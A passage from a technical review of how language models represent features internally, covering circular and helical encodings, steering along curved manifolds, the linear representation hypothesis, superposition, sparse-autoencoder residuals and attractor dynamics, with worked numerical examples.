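These experiments show that later layers read the starting day from the circle, but not that they add days by rotating it in sevenths of a turn, though a circle of weekdays could support that method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model represents "August" on a circle of months but works out "six months after August" with the same base-10 addition it uses for ordinary numbers. On this account, August acts as an 8, the sum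 is 14, and the model still has to convert that into February. They could also transplant activations between prompts of the form "a + b =" and the calendar prompts, with predictable results.

### Numbers on a helix

That base-10 addition may involve rotation around circles that represent numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the vector for a number *a* is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities. One is *a* itself, and the others are the horizontal and vertical positions of *a* on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round once. A straight line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so they call the line combined with all four circles a generalised helix.

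To add 37 and 25 on the circle with ten steps, 37 is at seven tenths of a turn and 25 is at five tenths. Their sum is twelve tenths, the same position as two tenths, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with a hundred steps, the sum is at 62 hundredths of a turn. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart there, so a noisy reading might not distinguish 61 from 62, but they are 36 degrees apart on the ten-step circle. Together the circles give the answer's rough size and exact last digit.

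In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs use that helix to raise the score of the right answer. To check that the model depends on the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the vector for that number. Inserting the model's own vector for the right number raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, the leading principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial curve by 3.09. A helix fitted to the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

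The helix is an incomplete description of how numbers are represented. It did worse than principal components on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5, and solving equations like x − 12 = 0. The main direction of variation in GPT-J's number vectors also jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers separately.

Nikankin and colleagues had described the same skill, in some of the same models, as a collection of neurons with simple rules. The two accounts can be combined. A neuron that responds to one position on the ten-step circle would respond to results ending in a particular digit, such as 8, and Kantamneni and Tegmark were able to model the inputs of individual neurons as functions of the helix.

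### Position as distance from the centre

On the calendar circles, the angle carries the information. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that distance from the center carries it in gated recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a single running vector. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes these networks as representing a token's position in the sequence with concentric layers, like those of an onion.

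In a simplified version, the word "cat" might be (4, 0) in first position, (2, 0) in second and (1, 0) in third, while "dog" would be (0, 4), (0, 2) and (0, 1). The vector's direction gives the word, and its length gives the word's position. No single direction represents "second position", because moving from first to second changes the vector by (−2, 0) for "cat" and by (0, −2) for "dog". In this code, position has no subspace separate from the words, whereas the calendar circles lie in a plane that a researcher can isolate and edit.

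### Why a network would bend a line

In GPT-2 small, the years from 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve that winds through several dimensions, even though a straight line would seem to be enough to put them in order. Modell and colleagues ranked the years by their distance along the curve, and the ranking matched the true order with a correlation above 0.99.

According to them, the line bends because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums. Let z be the number of decades since 1900. If the network stores only z, a weighted sum can rise or fall steadily with the year, but it cannot peak in 1950. If the network also stores z², the sum 10z − z² peaks at 25 for 1950, and is 24 for 1940 and 1960 and 0 for 1900. The points (z, z²) form a parabola, and bending the line into this shape lets the next layer pick out any decade in one step. Each further power of z allows more complicated patterns but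 uses another dimension.

Modell and colleagues also proved that length along such a curve is proportional to the distance between the feature's values, however much the curve bends. They assumed that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on how far apart the values are. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so small equal steps in the feature produce small equal steps in activation space, which add up to the length of the curve. The straight-line distance between two distant points need not be proportional to the distance between their feature values.

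The circles for weekdays and months are also bent. Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's vectors in three dimensions and found that both circles weave up and down in the third dimension, which the flat plots had hidden. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that the weekdays form a circle.

These shapes may come from the training text. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from the same year that trace the similarity between weekdays to the statistics of the data. If neighbouring days appear in similar contexts, a model that learns those statistics would place them near each other even if it never has to count days. This would explain why GPT-2 has circles that it cannot use for calendar arithmetic.

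### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether the curves affect behaviour by comparing two ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B. For each answer, such as Wednesday, they averaged the activation vectors from all the prompts with that answer, and they drew a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the model's state from one answer to another in fifty steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

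Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's favoured answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely than any single valid answer. This happens because the straight line cuts through the inside of the circle. Halfway between Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43), it is at (0.05, 0.22), near the centre, where no day's vector lies.

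The researchers drew a second curve through the model's output probabilities. When asked for the day four days after Monday, the model gives Friday most of the probability and the neighbouring days most of the rest, so the outputs also form a loop. The table shows how closely distances between activation vectors matched distances along the output curve, and how far steering pushed the outputs away from that curve.

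| Task | Match, measured along the curve | Match, measured in a straight line | Departure when steering along the curve | Departure when steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The match is less surprising than it looks because the vectors came from layer 28 of 32, so the model had little computation left to do before the output. The reverse experiment is more persuasive. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a series of outputs along the output curve and searched for activation vectors that would produce them, without using the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting vectors followed the activation curve with a fit of 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the fit was only 0.47, but that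 was still better than the 0.24 for a straight line.

Neither experiment shows that the curve is continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues drew the weekday curve through seven averages, and a smooth curve can be drawn through any seven points. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which also steers along curved paths, explicitly does not claim that a true smooth manifold exists, because its data consist of a few hundred distinct facts, each paraphrased about 21 ways.

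Whether a feature forms a curve probably varies from case to case. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared candidate shapes for dates, times of day, durations and historical events. For each shape, they calculated how far apart the items should be, looked for a projection of the activation vectors with those distances, and tested it on held-out vectors. Some features fitted circles best, others fitted lines, and others fitted clusters that were all equally far apart, as a list of separate items would be. The scores for different shapes were often close, so choosing between them took further statistical tests.

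They also found that the shape depends on the question. When prompts gave three people's birthdays, for example, the models arranged the dates differently depending on whether the question was who is oldest or who was born in spring. Adding noise to the subspace that contained the shape made the models reason worse, while the same noise in random subspaces had almost no effect. A manifold may therefore be more a temporary arrangement for the current task than a permanent map of a concept.

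### The strong and weak hypotheses

The circles, helices and concentric layers are counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, under which every feature is a direction, but they don't contradict the weak form. Lee and colleagues credit this distinction to Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who made it in 2024 because people were citing good evidence for the weak form as if it supported the strong one.

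The claim that every feature has a direction or a curve assumes that everything a network can do depends on some item inside it that represents the relevant fact. Smith also doubted this more basic assumption. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that a system can instead know something *tacitly*, by being disposed to behave in the right way. A network might move chess knights correctly because many partial habits combine to produce correct moves, even though no part of it represents the rule. Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that explores possible continuations before it moves. When it prefers a move because of a search two hundred moves deep, there may be nothing in the system that represents the reason.

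AlphaZero is an imperfect example, since its search is a conventional program that consults a neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model. It is also hard to show that a model lacks an explicit representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix that represents the answer to a sum, but anyone who had looked only at the arithmetic neurons might have concluded that the models represent sums only tacitly, through dozens of overlapping rules. Still, the possibility that an explicit representation is missing matters as much for people who look for curves as for those who look for directions, because both assume there is one to find.

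Lee and colleagues object instead that hardly anything could refute the weak hypothesis. If somebody shows that a feature is circular, a defender can answer that the hypothesis covers only "some" features. The number of papers that use the term rose from 11 in 2023 to 447 in 2025, and many cite the hypothesis to justify a linear method without testing whether it holds in their case.

The evidence is very uneven. Researchers have reported directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning, refusal, and the latitude and longitude of places, as well as circles for calendar terms and spirals for numbers and the periodic table. Jack Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that relations between words that often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, tend to be linear, but they found no linear relation for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. The clearest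 directions are usually in the middle layers, although the mathematical arguments for expecting directions apply only to the last layer.

Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. They propose that each claim should specify a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs, and whether the model uses the feature or it can merely be read from the vectors. This would prevent a good deal of confusion, particularly about circles. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace, and Tiblias and colleagues define the hypothesis to include manifolds, so the same circle can refute one version of the hypothesis and confirm another.

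### How defenders of directions reply

The best-known example of why researchers shouldn't give up on directions too early is a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes of the model's activations could classify a square's piece as black or white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence for a non-linear code. But when Neel Nanda and colleagues used probes in 2023 to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move ("my piece") from the opponent's ("your piece"), accuracy rose to 99% in the fourth layer.

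The two descriptions contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is. Suppose the value along a direction is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black piece is then +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Over a whole game, black and white pieces both average roughly zero, so no fixed direction can separate them. The model did represent the board linearly, but the researchers had looked for each piece's color instead of whether it belonged to the player to move.

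The circles might also be redescribed as sets of directions, but this would require parts that vary separately, as "mine" does, and nobody has proposed any for the weekdays. The horizontal and vertical positions are each directions, but on a circle they always constrain each other. This is why Engels and colleagues built their test around whether the parts are independent.

A defender can also accept the circles and argue that they are built from separate features. If a network had a feature for each month, a text about 28 January could activate the January feature strongly and the February feature weakly. Texts about dates throughout the year would then trace a loop because the features for neighbouring months overlap. Modell and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can still be useful if there are curves, since researchers found several of the curves by combining an autoencoder's directions.

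However, rebuilding a curve from the directions in a dictionary would be weak evidence that the curve consists of those parts. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can rebuild every point on a flat circle with at most two of them active at a time. For instance, the point at 60 degrees is the sum of the first two directions at full strength. Rotating all three directions together by any angle would work equally well, so the reconstruction gives no reason to think that the network has features at those three positions.

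The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues itself rules out such arrangements. It requires that no atom's direction be a combination of a few others, and a plane can contain only two such directions. Engels and colleagues describe the weekdays as lying on a cone, which occupies three dimensions, because the strength of the feature varies as well as the day. If the weekdays lie exactly on a cone, there cannot be seven weekday atoms. If Modell and colleagues are right that the circle also curves through further dimensions, more atoms may be possible. The number of dimensions the weekdays occupy is therefore a better test of the atomic account than whether one can rebuild the circle.

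### Whether the two descriptions predict anything different

Steering alone cannot show which view is right, because both can explain the results. Someone who believes in separate weekday features can say that the path along the curve turns down Monday while turning up Tuesday, then turns down Tuesday while turning up Wednesday, and so on. The straight line would then turn down Monday while turning up Thursday, leaving both partly active in the middle. However, only the curve gave Wurgaft and colleagues a reason to predict that one path would work better.

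The views do differ over values that nobody has measured yet. A curve fitted to some values of a feature predicts where the others will be, which a list of unrelated directions cannot do. Kantamneni and Tegmark left some numbers out when fitting their helix and found that these lay where expected, between their neighbours. The helix is also far more compact than such a list, since it describes a hundred numbers with nine vectors.

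Phrases such as "very late on Monday" allow a similar comparison. If "very late" were a separate feature with its own direction, it would shift every weekday's vector the same way. In Mistral, it shifts each day round the circle towards the next one, so the direction is different for each day. A believer in separate features can reasonably reply that "very late on Monday" partly activates the Tuesday feature, but this relies on knowing which days are neighbours, and only the circle contains that information.

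Larger dictionaries could provide a sharper test. Under the recovery principle, the features for dates should stop splitting once a dictionary contains all their atoms. If dates lie on a continuous loop, the features would keep splitting as the dictionary grew, dividing the year into shorter stretches, from seasons to months to weeks, and the boundaries could change with each random seed.

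## Whether features combine by addition

The sum-of-features, symbol-structure and manifold views all describe an activation vector as a sum. The parts being added are fixed directions in the first view, bound pairs of item and position in the second, and points on curves in the third. None of these views establishes whether the effects of the parts also add up, because that depends on what later layers do with the vector.

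Some effects must fail to add up, because if every layer responded additively to its input, the whole network would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of the input numbers, and extra layers would contribute nothing. Researchers can investigate where additivity fails and by how much.

### Where effects stop adding up

Suppose the vectors for two features, a and b, add in the residual stream. The table uses invented numbers to show the output of four kinds of step in a transformer with neither feature present, with one, and with both. The last column is the interaction term.

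| Step | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (ReLU) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Softmax attention | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| Multiplicative gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Normalisation | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.23 | −0.37 |

In the first row, each feature adds 2 to a neuron's input and the bias subtracts 3. One feature alone gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, while both together give 1. The neuron is therefore active only when a and b are both present, which would be impossible if its response were additive.

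An attention head scores each token it can attend to. The softmax function converts the scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In the table's example, two tokens start with scores of 0, and each feature adds 2 to the first token's score. Either feature alone raises that token's weight from 0.50 to 0.88, but adding the other raises it only to 0.98. Each score also depends on the dot product of a vector from the current token and a vector from the other token, so a feature of one token can determine whether a feature of the other has any effect.

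In gated MLPs, each hidden entry is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. If we ignore that function and both sums start at 0, with feature a adding 3 to the first and feature b adding 2 to the second, the product is 6 with both features and 0 with either alone.

Normalisation divides the whole vector by a measure of its length. In the last row, feature a contributes 3 along one axis, b contributes 12 along another, and everything else in the vector contributes 4 along a third. Without b, the vector's length is 5, so the normalised value for a is 3/5. With b, the length is 13 and the value falls to 3/13, although a's own contribution has not changed. The effect is small when one feature among hundreds changes, because the length hardly changes, but it is larger when an experimenter steers with a large vector, which shrinks the normalised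 values of all the other features.

### Linear and non-linear superposition

Under superposition, a network's state can be a sum of feature vectors even when the reading of a feature is not additive. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey, analyses a toy case in which two on/off features share one dimension, one as a positive number and the other as a negative one. The state is exactly the sum of the two feature vectors, and a ReLU reads the first feature from it. The second feature has no effect on that reading when it is alone, but cancels the first when both are present.

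Shi and colleagues score each reading by R², the share of a feature's variance that it recovers. A perfect reading scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, the ReLU reading scores 0.95. The best linear reading scores 0.5 no matter how rare the features are, because half the variance in the stored number comes from the other feature.

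*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) bases a definition on this difference. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and some decoder can recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. A feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder reaches that accuracy, and in *non-linear superposition* if only a non-linear decoder does. In the linear case, each feature changes the decoder's output by a fixed amount, whatever other features are present.

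They applied the test to an autoencoder with the same design as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, but trained on Wikipedia text. Each input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which words from a fixed vocabulary appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. The vocabulary was the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Words are correlated in realistic ways, unlike the toy features, but the researchers still know exactly which features the network has to store.

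They froze the trained encoder and trained a new decoder without a ReLU. With a threshold of 0.5, an autoencoder with 800 dimensions represented the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and another 4,073 in non-linear superposition. The other 5,405 words were in neither group, presumably in most cases because even the ReLU decoder recovered less than half their variance.

These counts depend heavily on the threshold. A word that scores 0.6 with the linear decoder and 0.8 with the ReLU counts as linear at a threshold of 0.5, as non-linear at 0.7, and as neither at 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 is also awkward because the two features that share one dimension score exactly 0.5 with a linear decoder. They would count as linear, although they are the standard example of a code that needs a ReLU. Prieto and colleagues give the counts for only one threshold and one size of autoencoder, so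 the result is better evidence for a link between frequency and linear reading than for any particular ratio.

The result for the twelve months does not depend on the threshold. Their directions all overlap, but a linear decoder still recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

### Whether overlap is only noise

In the toy models, overlap between feature directions caused interference that the ReLU had to filter out. This would be a complete account of overlap if features were unrelated to one another.

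Prieto and colleagues found that overlap can instead improve a reading when features tend to occur together. Suppose two words always appear together and share one dimension, each with a weight of 0.71. When both are present, the state is 1.41, and multiplying it by 0.71 gives the correct reading of 1 for each word. Half of each reading comes from the other word, so if one word appeared alone, its reading would be only 0.5.

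Similarly, the Wikipedia autoencoder hardly reconstructs "Beatles" when it is the only word in the input. In real passages, the word's R² is above 0.5, and the surrounding words improve its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contain it. The band members' surnames also raise the reading for "Beatles" when the word is missing, but a negative bias and the ReLU then remove this false signal. The reconstruction of one word can therefore depend on both helpful overlap and non-linear filtering.

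The helpful kind of overlap was more common when the researchers gave the model few dimensions or used weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. Giving each of 10,000 words its own direction of length 1 requires a total squared weight of about 10,000, while a linear code that uses only the 800 main patterns of co-occurrence requires about 800.

The months formed a circle in this autoencoder because January appears with December and February more often than with August. Defenders of separate features can cite this as an example of a circle built from twelve features, each with its own direction. But the autoencoder is small and was trained only to reconstruct which words were in its input, so this result can't show that the calendar circles in larger language models have the same origin.

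Prieto and colleagues also describe a case in which values do not combine by addition. They trained a small network to say where one American city lies relative to another, and found that it stored the cities' coordinates linearly. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when they kept only the coordinates in the city vectors, and to 22.4% when they removed only the coordinates. Doubling a latitude gives a different place, not a stronger version of the same one. Adding the latitudes of Seattle (48° north) and Denver (40° north) gives 88° north, which is near the North Pole. The values of a quantity that a linear probe can read therefore need not combine like features that are present or absent.

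### Related meanings in language models

In full-sized language models, too, features overlap more when their meanings are related. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied the vectors with which words enter the residual stream. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel or foolish–wise, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They compared these directions with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on the same scales.

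The positions of 301 words along the directions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. In Gemma 3 12B, many pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.05, but many others had one between 0.1 and 0.3, far more than random directions would. The pairs with the highest similarity were generally those that people's ratings also linked, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two.

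An earlier method by Park and colleagues removes much of this overlap by rescaling the space until the word vectors vary equally in all directions. It reduces the side effects of steering, but Kozlowski and colleagues found that it also lowered the match with human ratings by about 20%. This drop suggests that the overlap is not only noise, since removing noise should have improved the match or left it unchanged.

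They then steered the models by adding a vector along one scale to the vector for a word such as "winter". The added vector was 35% as long as the word's own vector, and they rescaled the sum to the word vector's original length. They then asked the model whether it associated the word more with, for example, "kind" or "cruel". Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to choose "kind". Across pairs of scales, the size of this side effect was roughly proportional to the cosine similarity of the two directions. For the most similar pairs, it averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, and was smaller in the 12B and 27B models. The pattern also appeared, somewhat more weakly, in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

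Geometry explains part of this. If the word vector has length 1 and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, a step of 0.35 along the first also moves the vector by 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 along the second, so a linear reading along the second would change. But the model's answer comes after dozens of non-linear layers, and it did not have to follow the same rule.

A believer in separate features has a good reply, which is that "kind" and "beautiful" may not be basic features at all. Suppose that both contain a general feature for "good", along with something of their own:

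- kind = (0.5, 0.87, 0)
- beautiful = (0.5, 0, 0.87)

The directions for "beautiful" and "kind" have a cosine similarity of 0.25, even though the three features underlying them are perpendicular. Steering towards "beautiful" would make a word better in general, and therefore kinder. The data are compatible with this explanation: three underlying patterns accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales had been independent, and the strongest pattern ran from bad to good. The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues would also lead us to expect this result, if these scales are treated as molecules.

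The overlap between features for common, related concepts is not just noise. It could still plausibly be noise for the millions of rare, unrelated features that a large model may store, which seldom occur together. Kozlowski and colleagues tested 28 scales that psychologists had chosen partly because people use them often, so their results provide little evidence about the overlap between, for example, mechanical bearings and species of milkvetch.

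### What sparse autoencoders leave out

One can test the claim that states are sums of a few features by subtracting the sum from the vector and measuring what remains. Researchers call this remainder *dark matter*, and it is substantial. Shi and colleagues report that each of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

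More recent figures are a little better. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for dictionaries of 8,192 features, measured on captioned photographs. For text vectors from Gemma 3 4B, the residual was 0.28 with 32 active features and 0.22 with 128. For DINOv2-large, an image model, it was 0.40 with 32 and 0.32 with 128. The paper presents these residuals as small enough to justify assuming that states are sparse sums. It is partly a matter of judgement how large the residual can be before that assumption fails.

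Larger dictionaries reduce the remainder, but perhaps not to zero. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, another paper by Joshua Engels and colleagues, the unexplained share of variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B follows the formula

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^−0.317

which gives about 31% for 16,384 features, 25% for 131,072, and 22% for a million. Even an infinitely large dictionary would leave 18.6%. That limit is an extrapolation well beyond the dictionaries they measured, so it could be wrong.

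A floor, if there is one, is stronger evidence against *sparse* sums than against sums in general. Engels and colleagues suggest that activation vectors contain a dense component, spread over so many dimensions that no short list of features can express it, but a vector made of sparse features plus a dense component is still a sum. In support of some such structure, they used a linear formula to partly predict the remainder from the original vector. The average R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the dictionary, and was lower for larger dictionaries. Shi and colleagues list other possible causes, including rare features that the autoencoder never learned, curved features that would take many directions to cover, and training penalties that make the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths.

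The remainder affects the model's behaviour. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions changed the model's output probabilities 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size did. If the remainder were unimportant noise, the reconstructions should have changed them no more than the random errors did. Samuel Marks and colleagues found that leaving out the remainder in the residual stream severely disrupted their feature-based model of a network's circuits, while leaving it out in attention and MLP layers did less harm.

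Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues made another estimate using circuit tracing. They replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with ten million features and traced paths of influence from the input to the output. Weighted by strength, 39% of the paths passed through error terms, which stand for what the features leave unexplained. The figure was 63% for an older design of the same total size. Some of this improvement may be an artefact, because the new design's paths were shorter (2.3 steps on average instead of 3.7) and so had fewer chances to pass through an error term. A second score, which does not follow whole paths, improved only from 0.78 to 0.80.

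### A good sum can have the wrong parts

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the autoencoder had found the right features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simplest case, a network state that varies along a single direction. If the autoencoder may use two or more features at once, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct such a state perfectly.

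Suppose that the state is (6, 0), and that the network's states only ever vary along the first axis. A dictionary whose two features have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can express this state as five times the first plus five times the second, which is (3, 4) + (3, −4). If an experimenter ablates the first feature, the state becomes (3, −4), with a second coordinate of −4 even though the network never uses that coordinate. Tilting the directions further from the first axis can make this error arbitrarily large while the reconstruction stays perfect. An ablation experiment would then show large effects for both features, and a strong interaction between them if the next layer is non-linear, but the dictionary would be the source of these results.

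This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, which does not rule out alternative dictionaries that use more features per input than necessary. It shows what can go wrong when the researcher sets the number of features per input too high.

Shi and colleagues recount a 2026 experiment that illustrates the same worry. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These scored 0.87 on an automated test of how accurately a feature's written description predicts when the feature is active, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. Nearly random directions therefore do almost as well on some of the tests researchers use to judge dictionaries. They do much worse on others, such as using a few features to control a specific circuit, which shows that training does find something random directions lack.

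### Autoencoders with interaction terms

Interactions between features may explain the remainder. Claflin (2025), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposed that activation vectors encode both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". A plain sum of features will miss any part of the vector that depends on the product of two features' strengths.

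To look for interactions between features, Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then added a second network that uses the features' strengths to predict what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. One component of this network is linear, and the other uses products of the features' weighted strengths. It calculates these with little computation by squaring the sum of the weighted strengths, subtracting the square of each, and halving the result. For two features with strengths 2 and 3 and weights of 1, half of (5² − 2² − 3²) is 6, which is 2 × 3. If only one feature is active, the result is zero, so this component can represent only interactions.

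In the first version, Claflin trained the autoencoder first and the second network afterwards. The reconstruction error fell by 23%, but the linear component supplied 95.5% of the correction. Training everything together reduced the error by 41% compared with a plain autoencoder. The table shows how much the added components in this joint version reduced two measures of damage to the model's output.

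| Measure | Linear component alone | Product component alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output probabilities (KL divergence) | 50.9% | 8.6% | 51.9% |
| Loss in predicting the next token | 25.7% | 4.2% | 26.2% |

Claflin emphasises that the product component achieves 16.5% of the total improvement by itself, with only 3% of the parameters. But adding it to the linear component improves the first measure by just one percentage point and the second by half a point. In the version published at the AAAI conference, Claflin (2026) accepts that the non-linear gains largely overlap with the linear ones, and suggests that most of the computation on features may be simple.

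The linear component's gain is not evidence that features interact. A plain autoencoder already multiplies each feature's strength by a direction, and adding a second direction multiplied by the same strength is equivalent to changing the first. For example, 5 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = 5 × (1, 1). If both parts of Claflin's network receive the same strengths, a plain autoencoder could express everything the linear component does. The gain may come from easier training or from the extra parameters, which make up about a third of the whole network. Claflin trained a second autoencoder on the remainder, which brought no significant improvement, but did not report a comparison with a plain autoencoder of the same total size.

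Claflin also tested whether the product component influences what the model writes. Another autoencoder split that component into 7,500 features, one of which responded especially strongly to differences in formality and emotion between prompts. Claflin set this feature to various strengths and recorded the logits of four groups of words, one for each combination of formal or casual and emotional or neutral. The effect on emotional words depended on whether they were formal (p = 0.027), while a control feature showed no such pattern. This evidence is modest because it comes from one feature chosen out of thousands. Closing brackets and words like "that" activated the interaction features most strongly, so nobody yet knows what these features represent.

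OpenLLaMA may still represent combinations. An earlier layer could detect "surprise" together with "diagnosis" and write the result to the residual stream as a separate feature, in which case a product component would explain nothing more.

### On what scale addition holds

Most of the evidence that features combine by addition comes from reconstructing activations as sums of features. Researchers score these reconstructions by squared distance in activation space, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues, who calculated a direction for each word in a model's vocabulary. Each direction shows how small changes to the activations affect the chance that the model will produce that word. The best combination of 16 directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in the model's vector for a typical concept. Yet swapping this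 part between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%.

A direction can also have high variance but little effect on the network's output. Dan Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance at one point in a network had no effect on the output after the first token. A standard autoencoder used 593 features to represent that direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two. A dictionary that explains 80% of the variance may therefore explain much more or much less than 80% of what the network does.

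Measured by squared distance, adding features approximates the vector well, leaving perhaps 15% to 35% of the variance unexplained. Claflin's results suggest that products of features account for little of that remainder, at least in one layer of one model. Linear readings of the vector are additive by definition, but in the Wikipedia autoencoder they worked only for the most common words.

The evidence for addition is weakest for effects on the output. Kozlowski and colleagues found that probabilities changed roughly in proportion to moderate changes along one direction at a time. This does not imply that the effects of two changes made together would add up, and the experiments with GPT-2's attention heads found large interactions in logits when components had the same function. A more direct test would steer two features separately and then together, at several strengths, and calculate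 the interaction in both logits and probabilities. If effects add up only for small changes, halving both steering vectors should shrink the interaction to about a quarter of its size.

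## Whether internal states change gradually or in jumps

Every number in an activation vector can change by a tiny amount, so a network's state can always move slightly in any direction. The states can still be discrete in practice if small changes have little effect on later layers, while a larger change makes those layers respond as they would to a different state. A light switch has two states in this sense, even though its lever passes through every angle between on and off.

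### Attractors

The standard model of this behaviour is the Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982. In its simplest form, each unit is either +1 or −1, and each pair of units has a weight. To store a pattern, one sets a pair's weight to +1 if its two units have the same value in the pattern and to −1 if they differ. To update a unit, one multiplies every other unit's value by the weight between the two units and adds up the products. The unit becomes +1 if the sum is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero.

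Suppose a network of five units stores the pattern (+1, +1, +1, −1, −1), and noise flips the third unit, giving (+1, +1, −1, −1, −1). The third unit's weights to the other four are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so its weighted input is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the unit returns to +1. The network can also repair any two flipped units. If three units flip, the other two flip as well, and the network ends up in the pattern with every sign reversed, (−1, −1, −1, +1, +1), which the same weights also store. Each of these end states is an *attractor*, and the states that lead to it form its *basin*.

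Continuous numbers can behave the same way. One example is a rule that replaces a number x with tanh(2x), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The table shows the results of applying this rule repeatedly.

| Starting value | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
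| −0.1 | −0.20 | −0.64 | −0.95 |

Each round applies a gentle curve to the value. After one round, the result still depends a good deal on the starting value, but after six it depends almost entirely on the starting value's sign, so the combined curve is close to a step.

A transformer applies each of its layers once, and each layer has its own weights. Because it doesn't repeat one rule until its state settles, its states aren't guaranteed to approach an attractor, and researchers have to test whether they do.

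### Moving a state from one prompt to another

In an early test, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) took vectors from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them in random directions. The model's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This plateau did not appear when the test started from random vectors instead of ones the model had produced.

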